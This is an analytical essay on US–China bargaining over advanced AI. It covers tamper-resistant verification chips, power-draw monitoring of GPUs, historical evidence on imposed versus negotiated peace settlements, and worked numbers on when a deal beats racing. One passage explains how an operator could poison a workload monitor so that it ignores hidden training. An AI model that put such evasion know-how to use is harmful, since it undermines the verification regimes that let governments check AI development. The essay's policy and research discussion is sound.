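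The laboratory would protect its members only while it remained the best in the world. If a secret national project overtook it, the original problem would return. Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split the compute that runs finished models roughly equally, because a model is of little use without chips. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, an equal split of their total compute would require the United States to give up about 44% of its own. The leader would make its largest concession at the start, when it could still refuse.

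### Chips that prove or enforce what they do

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build part of the agreement into the chips. In the version Aarne and Petrie study, each AI chip would come with a small security processor, in a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could certify what the chip had computed, or block any computation that broke agreed rules.

Each country would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the devices' design. To guard against this, each device could contain one security processor from each country and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. Inspectors would also test finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, and a saboteur had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

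Under a verification agreement between the two countries, such chips would report what they were doing, and either government could stop complying at any time. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden work, and nobody could change the rules without cryptographic signatures from all or most of the member states.

A ruleset looks stronger, but Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, because what matters most is how much a state gains by cheating first. Let V be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, r the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first cheat wins. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating does not pay if

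V × (1 − r) × w < 1.

With V at 1.5 and r at 10%, the agreement holds as long as the side that cheats first has less than a 74% chance of winning. If China caught the United States cheating under a verification agreement, it could restart its own work at once. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips were still locked. The table uses illustrative figures for this difference in how soon the other side could respond.

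| | Verification agreement | Ruleset agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's response to cheating | Restarts at once | Must first unlock its chips |
| Cheat's chance of winning | 60% | 85% |
| Value of cheating | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Value of keeping the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Does it hold? | Yes | No |

A ruleset could be better than a verification agreement if a few hours of forbidden computing were enough for a decisive attack, because the ruleset might prevent the attack while the agreement would only reveal it. Aarne and Petrie consider such a fast attack implausible at present. A verification agreement could also collapse into a very fast race, since both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use.

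The result depends heavily on V. A government with linear values that could win everything instead of half would have a V of 2. For an agreement to hold, the first cheat's chance of winning would then have to stay below 56%, so even the verification agreement in the table would fail. With logarithmic values, V is only about 1.08, and even certain victory would not justify a 10% risk of catastrophe.

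By the same formula, a lead makes both designs harder to sustain. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a renewed race, cheating would be worth 1.08 under the assumptions in the table, slightly more than keeping the agreement. The deal could survive if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if China offered concessions that made the agreement at least 8% more valuable to the United States. The deal therefore need not depend on enforcement alone, but the weaker side may have to concede more to keep the stronger side in.

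### Limiting the lead or limiting its use

An agreement can be designed to prevent a large lead or only to restrict how the leader uses one. Aarne and Petrie call the first kind a balance-of-power guarantee. It might cap compute, require countries to share their best models, or let each side switch off many of the other's chips. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could keep its advantage but would promise not to threaten its rivals' security, for example by building missile defences that made their nuclear weapons useless.

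Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees because leaders could still collect most of the benefits of AI under them. But nobody can predict every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and checking that a country was developing none of them could require monitoring its whole research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the follower would have far less power to object. That gives followers a reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

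### How much of this exists?

Nobody has built a jointly controlled army, a self-punishing AI system or a joint American-Chinese frontier laboratory. Verification has advanced further. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the University of Oxford, judged that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. A year later, IFP estimated that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide worked on verification technology, and that most of the promising methods still lacked working prototypes.

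It is possible to infer what a chip is doing from the electricity it uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a graphics processor. A model trained to recognize permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, even when the operator disguised it in one of five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

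An operator who secretly ran training while permitted work was being recorded could teach the monitor to ignore training later, and nothing would reveal the error. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, which is very rough because it rests on a single alarm, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the readings before they could use the method in a large data centre.

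Other teams are testing how well such systems work on real equipment. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that recomputes some of the work to check what the operator declared, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its failures and successes. IFP wants a larger contest in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated.

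The chips are another weak point. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant hardware later.

Hidden chips remain hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that if dangerous AI comes to need less compute, inspectors can still control declared chips and track new ones, but finding hidden sites becomes impractical. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. By the previous section's estimate, a site of that size could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips are unknown.

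The verification tools closest to being ready also suit some agreements better than others. Checking that chips run only finished models is easier than checking that a training run stays within agreed limits (Lui, 2026, *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*). The easier check could support a pause in training, but a deal to grow in step would need the harder one. If the two countries signed a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert.

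Researchers from both countries have at least begun to work on the problem together. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, compared methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and found that they vary in maturity and need more testing. Export controls could provide some early experience with verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how measuring the time a chip takes to respond to trusted servers could confirm its location, a check that governments could later use for a treaty.

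### Is an unreliable deal worth signing?

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these mechanisms could work, but thinks leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust. It adds that a deal can be worth signing even if it might collapse. Suppose an even split has a 50% chance of lasting and otherwise leads to a race that either side is equally likely to win. If both sides have logarithmic values, signing is worth about 700 units to each, compared with 100 for racing immediately.

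A government that expected to be the victim of cheating would be more cautious. If it thought a collapse would leave it with only a 25% chance of winning, it should sign only if the deal had at least a 37% chance of lasting. So an imperfect enforcement mechanism can still be useful, provided it also keeps the honest side from falling far behind.

A leader that promises to share its gains later faces the same commitment problem, and the problem is worse if the goal of leading first is a generous agreement. Two near equals can each refuse to sign until the other accepts inspections, shared chip production or a mutual power to shut down data centres. A follower that negotiates after losing the race has little left to withhold, and the leader could take back whatever it offered. An offer that gave China only what it could defend anyway would be easier to believe, but worth much less. Leading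 first depends less on anyone believing a promise, though, because its supporters also want the lead for protection.

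## Do imposed settlements last longer than negotiated ones?

A state that leads in AI but whose promises nobody believes could dictate terms instead of negotiating them. Political scientists have compared imposed and negotiated settlements using two centuries of wars and smaller disputes, and several found that imposed ones last longer. Many people expect the opposite, because they think terms forced on a weaker state breed resentment.

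### How researchers measure a lasting peace

Researchers record how each dispute ended and then count the years until the same two states clash again. The Correlates of War project has the most widely used list of these disputes, covering threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816. Its coders record a dispute's outcome, such as a victory for one side or a stalemate, separately from its settlement, which is how the parties arrived at the terms that followed. A settlement is negotiated if they bargained over the terms and imposed if one side dictated them. The weaker state usually agrees in both cases, so its signature doesn't show that the two sides bargained. Many disputes end without any settlement.

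Some pairs of states are still at peace when the data end, so researchers use survival analysis. They count each unbroken peace as having lasted at least that long, and estimate the chance that conflict returns in any given year. If that chance is 3% a year, peace has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years (0.97²⁰). At 6%, it has a 29% chance.

Most survival models, which estimate how long peace lasts, assume that every peace eventually fails. Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, tests that assumption on 297 episodes of civil conflict. Fighting had resumed after 154 of them by 2006, but Williford estimates that about 30% of such conflicts would still not have resumed after 57 years. Some were probably over for good. So when researchers find that peace lasts longer after one kind of settlement, the usual models cannot show whether the settlement ended the conflict or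 only postponed its return.

### The record of dictated terms

In 2003 Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones. They argued that a state that has dictated a settlement is usually satisfied with it, so only the loser has to be deterred from starting another dispute. After a compromise, both states may want to change the terms, so each has to deter the other.

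If every dissatisfied state had a 3% chance of starting a new dispute each year, peace would have a 54% chance of lasting 20 years after an imposed settlement, which leaves one such state, and a 30% chance after a negotiated settlement, which leaves two. But this advantage would disappear if the loser of an imposed settlement were twice as likely to start one as a state that had compromised. The explanation therefore works only while the winner is strong enough to deter a resentful loser.

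*Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) follows pairs of states after 2,973 disputes between 1816 and 2001. Peace lasted longest after imposed settlements. The outcome of a dispute had no significant effect on how long peace lasted, so winning seems to have brought a longer peace only when the winner imposed terms.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. Caplan and Hoeffler's *Why Peace Endures* (2017) examined 205 periods of peace since 1990 and found "some indication" that negotiated settlements were more likely to break down than military victories. They were cautious because their statistics explained little about why peace lasts.

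The most extreme way to impose terms is to replace the other side's government. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined every ceasefire in wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when the victor installed a new regime. The effect faded over time if that regime was a puppet but not if it was a democracy. Reiter later wrote that installing a new regime kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

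Reiter (2011) reports in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that changing a defeated state's regime made civil war there eight times more likely. Invaders often wreck the institutions that keep order, as the United States did when it disbanded the Iraqi army. Denison (2020), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, describes a growing consensus among scholars that such operations often fail and have harmful side effects. These findings are compatible with a lasting peace between states, because a country fighting a civil war may be in no condition to attack its neighbours. A researcher who counts only wars between states would therefore miss the civil war and record a lasting peace.

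### The record of well-made agreements

Other researchers have asked which negotiated agreements last. In *Scraps of Paper* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasted longer after ceasefires when the agreements were stronger. Demilitarized zones, guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted. Fortna controlled for how decisively one side had won, how deadly the war had been and how strong each state was, so the result does not merely reflect strong agreements following easy wars. In *Peace Time*, Fortna adds that states put more work into agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, comparing strong and weak agreements without accounting for this would make the strong ones look less useful than they are.

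Suzanne Werner argued in 1999 that former enemies go back to war mainly when one of them thinks it could now get better terms, which is most likely after the balance of power has shifted. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Werner and Amy Yuen found that ceasefires made under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles. In 1956, for example, American and Soviet pressure stopped Israel, Britain and France in a war they were winning against Egypt, and Egypt and Israel fought again in 1967.

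Later work suggests that the kind of pressure matters. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2019) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that were made with and without pressure. Those made under diplomatic pressure tended to break down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but only severe pressure makes another war unattractive enough that the unhappy side would rather renegotiate. The UN secretary-general's appeals for limits on AI are diplomatic pressure.

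### Why the findings conflict

Lo and colleagues extended Fortna's data but, unlike Fortna, found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. The wars they added may explain part of the difference. Their data start in 1914 and so include the two world wars, after which the victors relied more on occupation or disarmament than on the measures Fortna studied. They also tested the effect of regime change, which can make a detailed ceasefire agreement unnecessary.

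The category of negotiated settlements also covers very different outcomes. According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, earlier studies recorded whether negotiations took place but not whether they produced a substantive agreement. A hurried truce that settled nothing would count the same as a detailed treaty. Outside governments have also pushed warring states into talks much more often since 1945, whether or not the fighting has shown who is stronger, so many negotiated settlements in the recent data are of the type that Werner and Yuen found to be fragile.

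Victors also choose when to impose terms, and they usually do so when they are much stronger than their opponent, who might have stayed quiet under any settlement. Suppose conflict returns within 20 years in 30% of disputes between unequal states and 60% of disputes between equals, whatever the settlement. Imposed settlements would then appear to last longer even though imposing them made no difference.

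| Settlement | Unequal disputes | Equal disputes | Share in which conflict returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 40 | 10 | 36% |
| Negotiated | 10 | 40 | 54% |

In this example, imposing terms has no effect on the risk, but a researcher who ignored the balance of power would conclude that it cuts the risk by a third. Researchers do control for the balance of power, using measures such as population, steel production and army size. But they cannot easily control for things victors knew that these measures miss, such as how demoralised the loser was.

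Most of the studies agree that the loser has more reason to challenge imposed terms as it recovers, because those terms rest on the winner's strength, and that negotiated terms face the same danger if they reflect the balance of power at signing. They disagree mostly about whether careful drafting can compensate for later shifts in power, and Fortna's results are more encouraging on this than those of Lo and colleagues.

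Grievances matter too, at least in civil wars. Williford re-examined work by Cyanne Loyle and Benjamin Appel on how governments deal with former rebels. Peace lasted longer after governments paid reparations, granted amnesties or put their own agents on trial, but not after they exiled opponents, purged them or tried only the losing side. So a government that has won can gain from restraint even when nobody forces it to show any.

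### Can a dominant state bind itself?

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that the winner of a major war can make its advantage last by limiting how it uses its power. Other states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. It can instead create institutions whose rules bind every member, including itself, and give weaker states a say. Those states accept its leadership because losing an argument there no longer threatens their survival. The winner gives up some immediate gains, but it spends less on coercion and fixes favourable rules that may still hold after its power declines.

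Ikenberry thinks a larger advantage gives the winner more to offer. He also thinks democracies are better at making such offers, because foreigners can see how they make decisions and lobby them, and because democracies find it harder to abandon commitments suddenly.

The worked example shows why a dominant state might want to bind itself. Suppose it could take nearly all 10,000 units today but might later be overtaken and reduced to 1. With logarithmic values, it should prefer a permanent even split if it sees more than about an 8% chance of being overtaken. If it had to give away only a tenth, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. With linear values, the thresholds are 50% and 10%. The state gains from the bargain only if the rival that overtook it would keep it, so the commitment problem arises again with the roles reversed. A state certain that it would lead forever would not have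 this reason to hold back.

In a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book, the political scientist Randall Schweller doubted that institutions could restrain such a powerful winner. On this view, the winner follows the rules while they suit it and ignores them when the stakes are high. Both sides can find support in Ikenberry's main historical cases, the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945.

### 1815

After Napoleon's first defeat, in 1814, the allies left France with roughly its borders of 1792, and the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, took part in the Congress of Vienna. Napoleon then returned and lost at Waterloo. The allies demanded 700 million francs and occupied part of France, but they withdrew in 1818, two years before the limit they had set, and admitted France to their regular consultations. The great powers did not go to war with one another until 1854, when Britain and France fought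 Russia in the Crimea.

Ikenberry sees the 1815 Vienna settlement as only a partial case of binding, because several of the main powers were autocracies whose promises depended on one ruler. The historian Paul Schroeder puts more weight on a change in how statesmen thought, after they had learned from a generation of war that the old pursuit of advantage ruined everyone. Critics point to the people who had no say in the settlement. Poland remained divided, and Austrian troops crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821.

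The allies had also restored the Bourbon kings to the French throne, and a revolution removed them in 1830. This fits Lo and colleagues' finding that the benefits of an installed puppet fade, though their data begin a century later. Peace survived because the other powers accepted the new king.

### 1919

German delegates had almost no part in drafting the Treaty of Versailles and signed it under threat of invasion. Germany lost about 13% of its territory in Europe, had to limit its army to 100,000 men and owed reparations that the victors had not yet calculated. The treaty set up the League of Nations, which President Wilson hoped would bind the victors too. But the US Senate rejected the treaty, and a British and American promise to defend France lapsed.

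The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had advised the British delegation, argued that the terms of the Treaty of Versailles were too harsh for Europe to recover and would lead to revenge. But the historian Sally Marks argued that Germany could have paid much more than it did and that the victors failed to enforce the terms. Germany's potential strength had also survived the war, while the Austrian and Russian empires to its east had collapsed. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, France did not resist.

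Peace between Germany and its former enemies lasted 20 years. In both accounts, the victors could uphold the terms only by staying stronger than Germany. Keynes's reading suggests that they should have demanded less, while Marks's suggests that they should have been ready to fight to enforce their demands.

### 1945

After the Second World War, the victors occupied Germany and Japan and replaced both governments. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003, examines how the Americans got their way in Japan. Japanese politicians resisted American demands over the political system, the economy and, once the Cold War was under way, rearmament. Japan regained its independence in 1952 and has never gone back to war.

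The United States mostly bargained with western Europe. It provided Marshall Plan aid, joined NATO and accepted rules on money and trade that also applied to itself. This is Ikenberry's strongest case, and NATO supports his argument by having outlived the Soviet threat that brought its members together. Schweller gives more of the credit to that threat, because frightened allies had good reason to accept American leadership whatever the institutions. The United States also set rules aside when they became burdensome. In 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended the monetary system it had designed.

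In eastern Europe, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments and sent troops to preserve communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. These governments lasted about 40 years and fell within months of one another in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Apart from the Soviet invasions, the western and eastern arrangements both kept the peace between their members for most of that time. The difference in how people felt about the two became obvious only once members were free to leave.

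The famous cases of Germany and Japan have little effect on the statistics on disputes. The Correlates of War list of states omits both countries for the years they were occupied, so studies that rely on it do not count the years just after 1945 as a success for imposed peace.

### Dictating terms with an AI lead

Most of the disputes that Quackenbush and Venteicher studied never became wars, so their findings are more relevant to a contest over AI than studies of ceasefires are, but they do not show that an American lead in AI would produce stable terms. Battles give both sides evidence of who is stronger, and Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires last longer when that evidence is consistent. AI test scores are much less convincing evidence of a lead, because its size depends on which index is used. Beijing might accept American terms because of a lead that it later decided was never real.

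The United States could not impose terms on China as the Allies did on Germany and Japan. The strongest finding in favour of dictated terms is that peace lasts longer after regime change, but this offers Washington little practical guidance because no state has installed a new government in a country with nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed coalition would try to change how China's leaders govern by excluding China rather than occupying it.

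Researchers count a settlement as successful as long as the parties do not fight, but an AI agreement also has to stop forbidden work. In the 1920s and early 1930s, Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Researchers measuring how long peace lasts would count those years as peaceful. A secret AI project could do its damage while the agreement still appeared to be working.

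An early agreement has a different weakness, which is that the United States and China would sign it without a contest to show who was stronger, and would expect the balance to change afterwards. Werner's work suggests that this is when a state is most tempted to reopen a deal. Fortna's results give some reason to think that inspections and outside guarantees would help. Unlike the parties to the agreements in the data, both governments would also know when signing that one of them was likely to pull ahead, and could write terms that allowed for it.

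A short lead would make dictated terms fragile. Suppose the United States forced limits on China while holding a one-year lead, and Chinese laboratories closed the gap 18 months later through secret work or better algorithms. China would then have the same reason as Germany in the 1930s to challenge the terms, but would have recovered in a fraction of the time. Washington could preserve the imbalance for longer by restricting China's chips as well as its models, but only if it kept enforcing the limits, which the victors of 1919 stopped doing.

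If the leader stayed ahead for good, the loser would never recover enough to demand better terms, so dictated terms could last even if they were unjust or unwelcome. The leader would also lack the main reason Ikenberry gives for binding itself to rules, because it would not expect to need their protection later. Soviet control of eastern Europe ended when Soviet leaders would no longer send soldiers to defend it. A leader that used AI systems to enforce its terms would depend on far fewer people, so resentment on the losing side or doubts among the leader's own officials would be less likely to end the arrangement.

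## When does bargaining now beat waiting for a lead?

A state that could impose lasting terms after winning the AI race has little reason to bargain now, unless it might lose or the race might end in disaster. The weight it should give those dangers depends on how long a deal would probably last. The comparison below combines these factors in one calculation for the United States, the state more likely to win. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

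### How reliable must a deal be?

Suppose the winner takes 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1, as in Forethought's example, and the United States has logarithmic values. On a natural-log scale, winning is worth 9.21, an even split 8.52, and losing or catastrophe 0. (The earlier figures were smaller because they used base 10, but the comparison is the same.) Continuing the race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A lasting deal removes that risk, but a deal that collapses restarts the race and lowers the United States' chance of winning by 20 percentage points, because China has caught up in the meantime.

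With an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 9.21 = 6.63 to the United States. If it signs a deal that fails, its chance falls to 60%, and the race is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 9.21 = 4.97. A deal that lasts is worth 8.52. Compared with racing now, signing therefore gains 1.89 if the deal lasts and loses 1.66 if it fails. Signing is worthwhile if the deal has at least a 1.66 / (1.66 + 1.89), or 47%, chance of lasting.

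| American chance of winning | Value of racing | Lost if the deal fails | Gained if it lasts | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.14 | 1.66 | 4.37 | 27% |
| 80% | 6.63 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 47% |
| 95% | 7.87 | 1.66 | 0.64 | 72% |

The loss from a failed deal is the same in every row, but the gain from a lasting deal shrinks as victory becomes more likely.

Assuming linear values changes the answer much more than changing the odds does. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and an even split 0.5. At even odds of winning, racing is worth 0.45 and a failed deal is worth 0.27, so by signing the United States risks 0.18 to gain 0.05. The deal must be at least 78% reliable to be worth signing. At 80% odds, racing is worth 0.72, so an even split is not worth signing, however reliable it is.

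An unequal split can make the deal worth signing. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning and gets 80% of the total, a government with linear values should sign if the deal is at least 69% reliable. China would accept the remaining 20%, since racing would be worth only 0.18 to it. For a government with logarithmic values, the larger share lowers the reliability threshold only from 47% to 41%.

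| Change to the example, at 80% odds | Reliability needed, logarithmic values | Reliability needed, linear values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | No deal |
| United States gets 80% instead of half | 41% | 69% |
| Race has a 40% risk of catastrophe | 21% | 86% |
| Failed deal costs 10 points instead of 20 | 31% | No deal |
| Failed deal also raises the risk from 10% to 40% | 64% | No deal |

At the 40% risk in Gan's main example, even a linear government will bargain, but only for a deal that is very likely to last.

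These calculations compare signing now with racing to the end, but a government could also wait a year and then decide. Suppose the deal is 60% reliable, and within a year the American odds will move from 80% to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. With logarithmic values, signing today is worth 7.10. A government that waited would race if the odds rose to 95% and sign if they fell to 65%, which is worth 7.24 on average. Waiting is slightly better if the delay does no harm and China would still sign. An extra 2% chance of disaster during the year would cancel the advantage.

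### Which inputs do people disagree about?

Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and Forethought have not published full sets of these numbers, so some entries in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Input | Anthropic | AI Futures Project | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chance of winning | High, if Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls | Better than China's, but the lead is too short to make AI safe | Uncertain; its example starts at even odds |
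| Value of winning outright | Very high, because it fears authoritarian control of AI | Less important than avoiding an AI takeover | Little more than that of an even split |
| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Manageable with the right choices | High | Disputed, and important to the verdict on Plan A |
| Chance that a deal lasts | Low until states can verify a pause | About 50% over ten years | More hopeful than not |
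| Cost of a failed deal | Large, because whoever kept going could inherit the lead | Smaller if both sides keep chips in storage | Large under Plan A, which helps China catch up |

America's odds of gaining a lead depend partly on policy. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The critic who asked whether Plan A was really a deal is less sure that China will fall behind, noting that it leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. If the critic is right, Washington should accept a less reliable deal, but Beijing has less reason to want one. The AI Futures Project conceded the point and replied that whichever side is falling behind will usually want a deal more.

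The dispute over catastrophe is sharper. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his latest essay, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland takes Amodei's essay to imply that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so requires an international agreement.

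*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one that only caps compute, and 20% with no slowdown. If every shortfall from a great future were a catastrophe, the race would carry an 80% risk. A United States with 80% odds would then need a deal to be only 5% likely to last, or 11% with linear values. The 80% risk is too high, because a future can disappoint without being catastrophic, but a deal can be worth signing at a much lower risk. The project gives a deal roughly even odds of lasting ten years. With linear values and 80% odds, a deal that is 50% reliable is worth signing if the race has more than a 50% risk of catastrophe.

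The author also sees about a 20% risk that a secret project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force everyone to react. Some of that risk overlaps with the risk of breakdown, so the two figures can't simply be added. Others would assume a deal is much less reliable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement against it. That history is a fair reason to distrust promises that depend on Chinese regulators, but it matters less for a limit that inspectors could check by counting chips.

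The loss from a failed treaty is the input that negotiators can change most directly, by making sure the parties can get back what they staked. Plan A stores chips for this purpose, and the stores could also hold models and specialised hardware that runs only safer kinds of AI.

In its critique of Plan A, Forethought doubts that this would fully restore the old balance, because China would keep the published algorithms and probably some of the best chip technology. It adds that the damage depends on how dangerous the race already was. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise the risk. If the risk were 10%, a failed deal that left huge numbers of new chips behind could raise it a lot. In the last row of the table of changes, this effect raises the reliability the United States would need from 47% to 64%.

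Anthropic's position makes most sense if the race is fairly safe and a failed deal would do a lot of damage, while the AI Futures Project's position makes most sense if the race is very dangerous. Better inspections would narrow their disagreement, because they would make a deal more reliable however dangerous the race is. Agreement on the odds of winning would help less.

### Negotiating while building a lead

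Washington could negotiate over AI while developing it quickly. NATO took a similar approach before the INF Treaty, when it prepared to deploy missiles while offering to cancel the deployment.

As the American lead grows, China becomes readier to sign a deal, but Washington becomes harder to satisfy. Giving the United States a larger share offsets only part of the second effect. With 95% odds, the United States would need a deal to be 72% reliable under an even split, and still 60% reliable if it received 80% of the total.

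Pressure is most likely to help when the other side knows what would end it. NATO stated its terms before the first missile arrived. Washington has not said what would make it lift its chip controls, and it tightened them days before a summit. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that the controls would remain whatever China signed, so the talks would only give American laboratories more time.

The history of the controls strengthens that suspicion. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, they stem partly from the idea, which spread among AI safety researchers, that governments could control AI by restricting chips. China gradually became the main target. Officials in Beijing who hear a safety argument for limiting compute therefore have some reason to ask whether the limits would fall mainly on China.

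Arms control can sound like a trap to Chinese listeners. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little about Chinese policy, but Americans who cite the Cold War as a model of cooperation may remind a Chinese audience that the Soviet Union collapsed.

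MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the safety talks and discuss only technical risks that both countries share. The talks would then look less like a cover for other aims, but Washington would leave its strongest bargaining chip unused.

### Trading the lead for verified limits

A leader could also offer to use its lead to slow down. Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in June, writing in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Center for American Progress quotes the company as wanting, by late summer, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", and notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun a formal pause.

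The offer is reasonable, but it requires no sacrifice until someone can verify a pause. Anthropic observes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly continued could take the lead. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposal as conditional and collective, because laboratories in several countries would have to stop together. Readers in China can see that the American companies will keep pulling ahead until that condition is met.

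Lifland would remove that doubt by having the US pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious. The two governments would then try to negotiate Plan A or the MIRI treaty. American companies would resume research only if China still seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Suppose a pause cuts the American chance of winning from 80% to 70%, and any deal that follows is 50% reliable. With logarithmic values and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the pause is a mistake even if it is certain to bring a deal. With a 40% risk, it is worthwhile if it has at least a 31% chance of bringing a deal that Washington would not otherwise get. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese progress to slow during a pause for lack of American models to copy, in which case the American chance of winning would fall by less than 10 percentage points.

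The United States would give up less if it traded access to a model. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written ahead of the May summit, suggests letting a negotiated list of important Chinese firms use Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on usage, and China would show restraint in return. China would get safer networks immediately, while the United States would keep the model and could withdraw access if China broke the deal.

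The essay shares the worry that a growing lead invites sabotage, and doubts that the two governments can have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China has comparable systems. If that is right, a lead is useful for a narrow exchange like this one, but extending it would make a wider agreement harder. Washington could make its offer more believable by freezing whatever it proposed to trade. If it offered to limit training while its companies started their largest training run yet, it would appear to be stalling.

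### Small agreements that make a larger one possible

A modest agreement that does little by itself can still be worth signing if it makes a later deal more reliable. In the main example, at 80% odds, a large deal with a 40% chance of lasting is slightly worse than racing (6.39 against 6.63). If a modest agreement raised that chance to 50%, the large deal would be slightly better than racing (6.75).

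MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to remain an exchange of good technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, without negotiation. They would send senior officials and technical experts together because a similar meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) likewise recommends "AI safety in parallel", a modest step that Sheehan considers vital.

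American companies can do some of the groundwork without waiting for Beijing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If these methods work there, negotiators will have tested methods to propose for Chinese laboratories. However, the methods will have been tested on a company that agreed to be monitored, which is easier than monitoring a state that wants to cheat.

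Some pressure is appropriate here, as long as laboratories can meet the requirements. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests that every model should pass a common safety test. Washington could require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub to check that foreign open models had passed before hosting them. Chinese laboratories would then have a commercial reason to take part, and China might adopt a similar system. But if Americans alone wrote the test and Chinese models kept failing it, the scheme would look like a trade barrier. Joint work on test methods would make that less likely, and the exchange Bessent promised would be a sensible place to start that work.

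### Agreeing in advance on what would trigger talks

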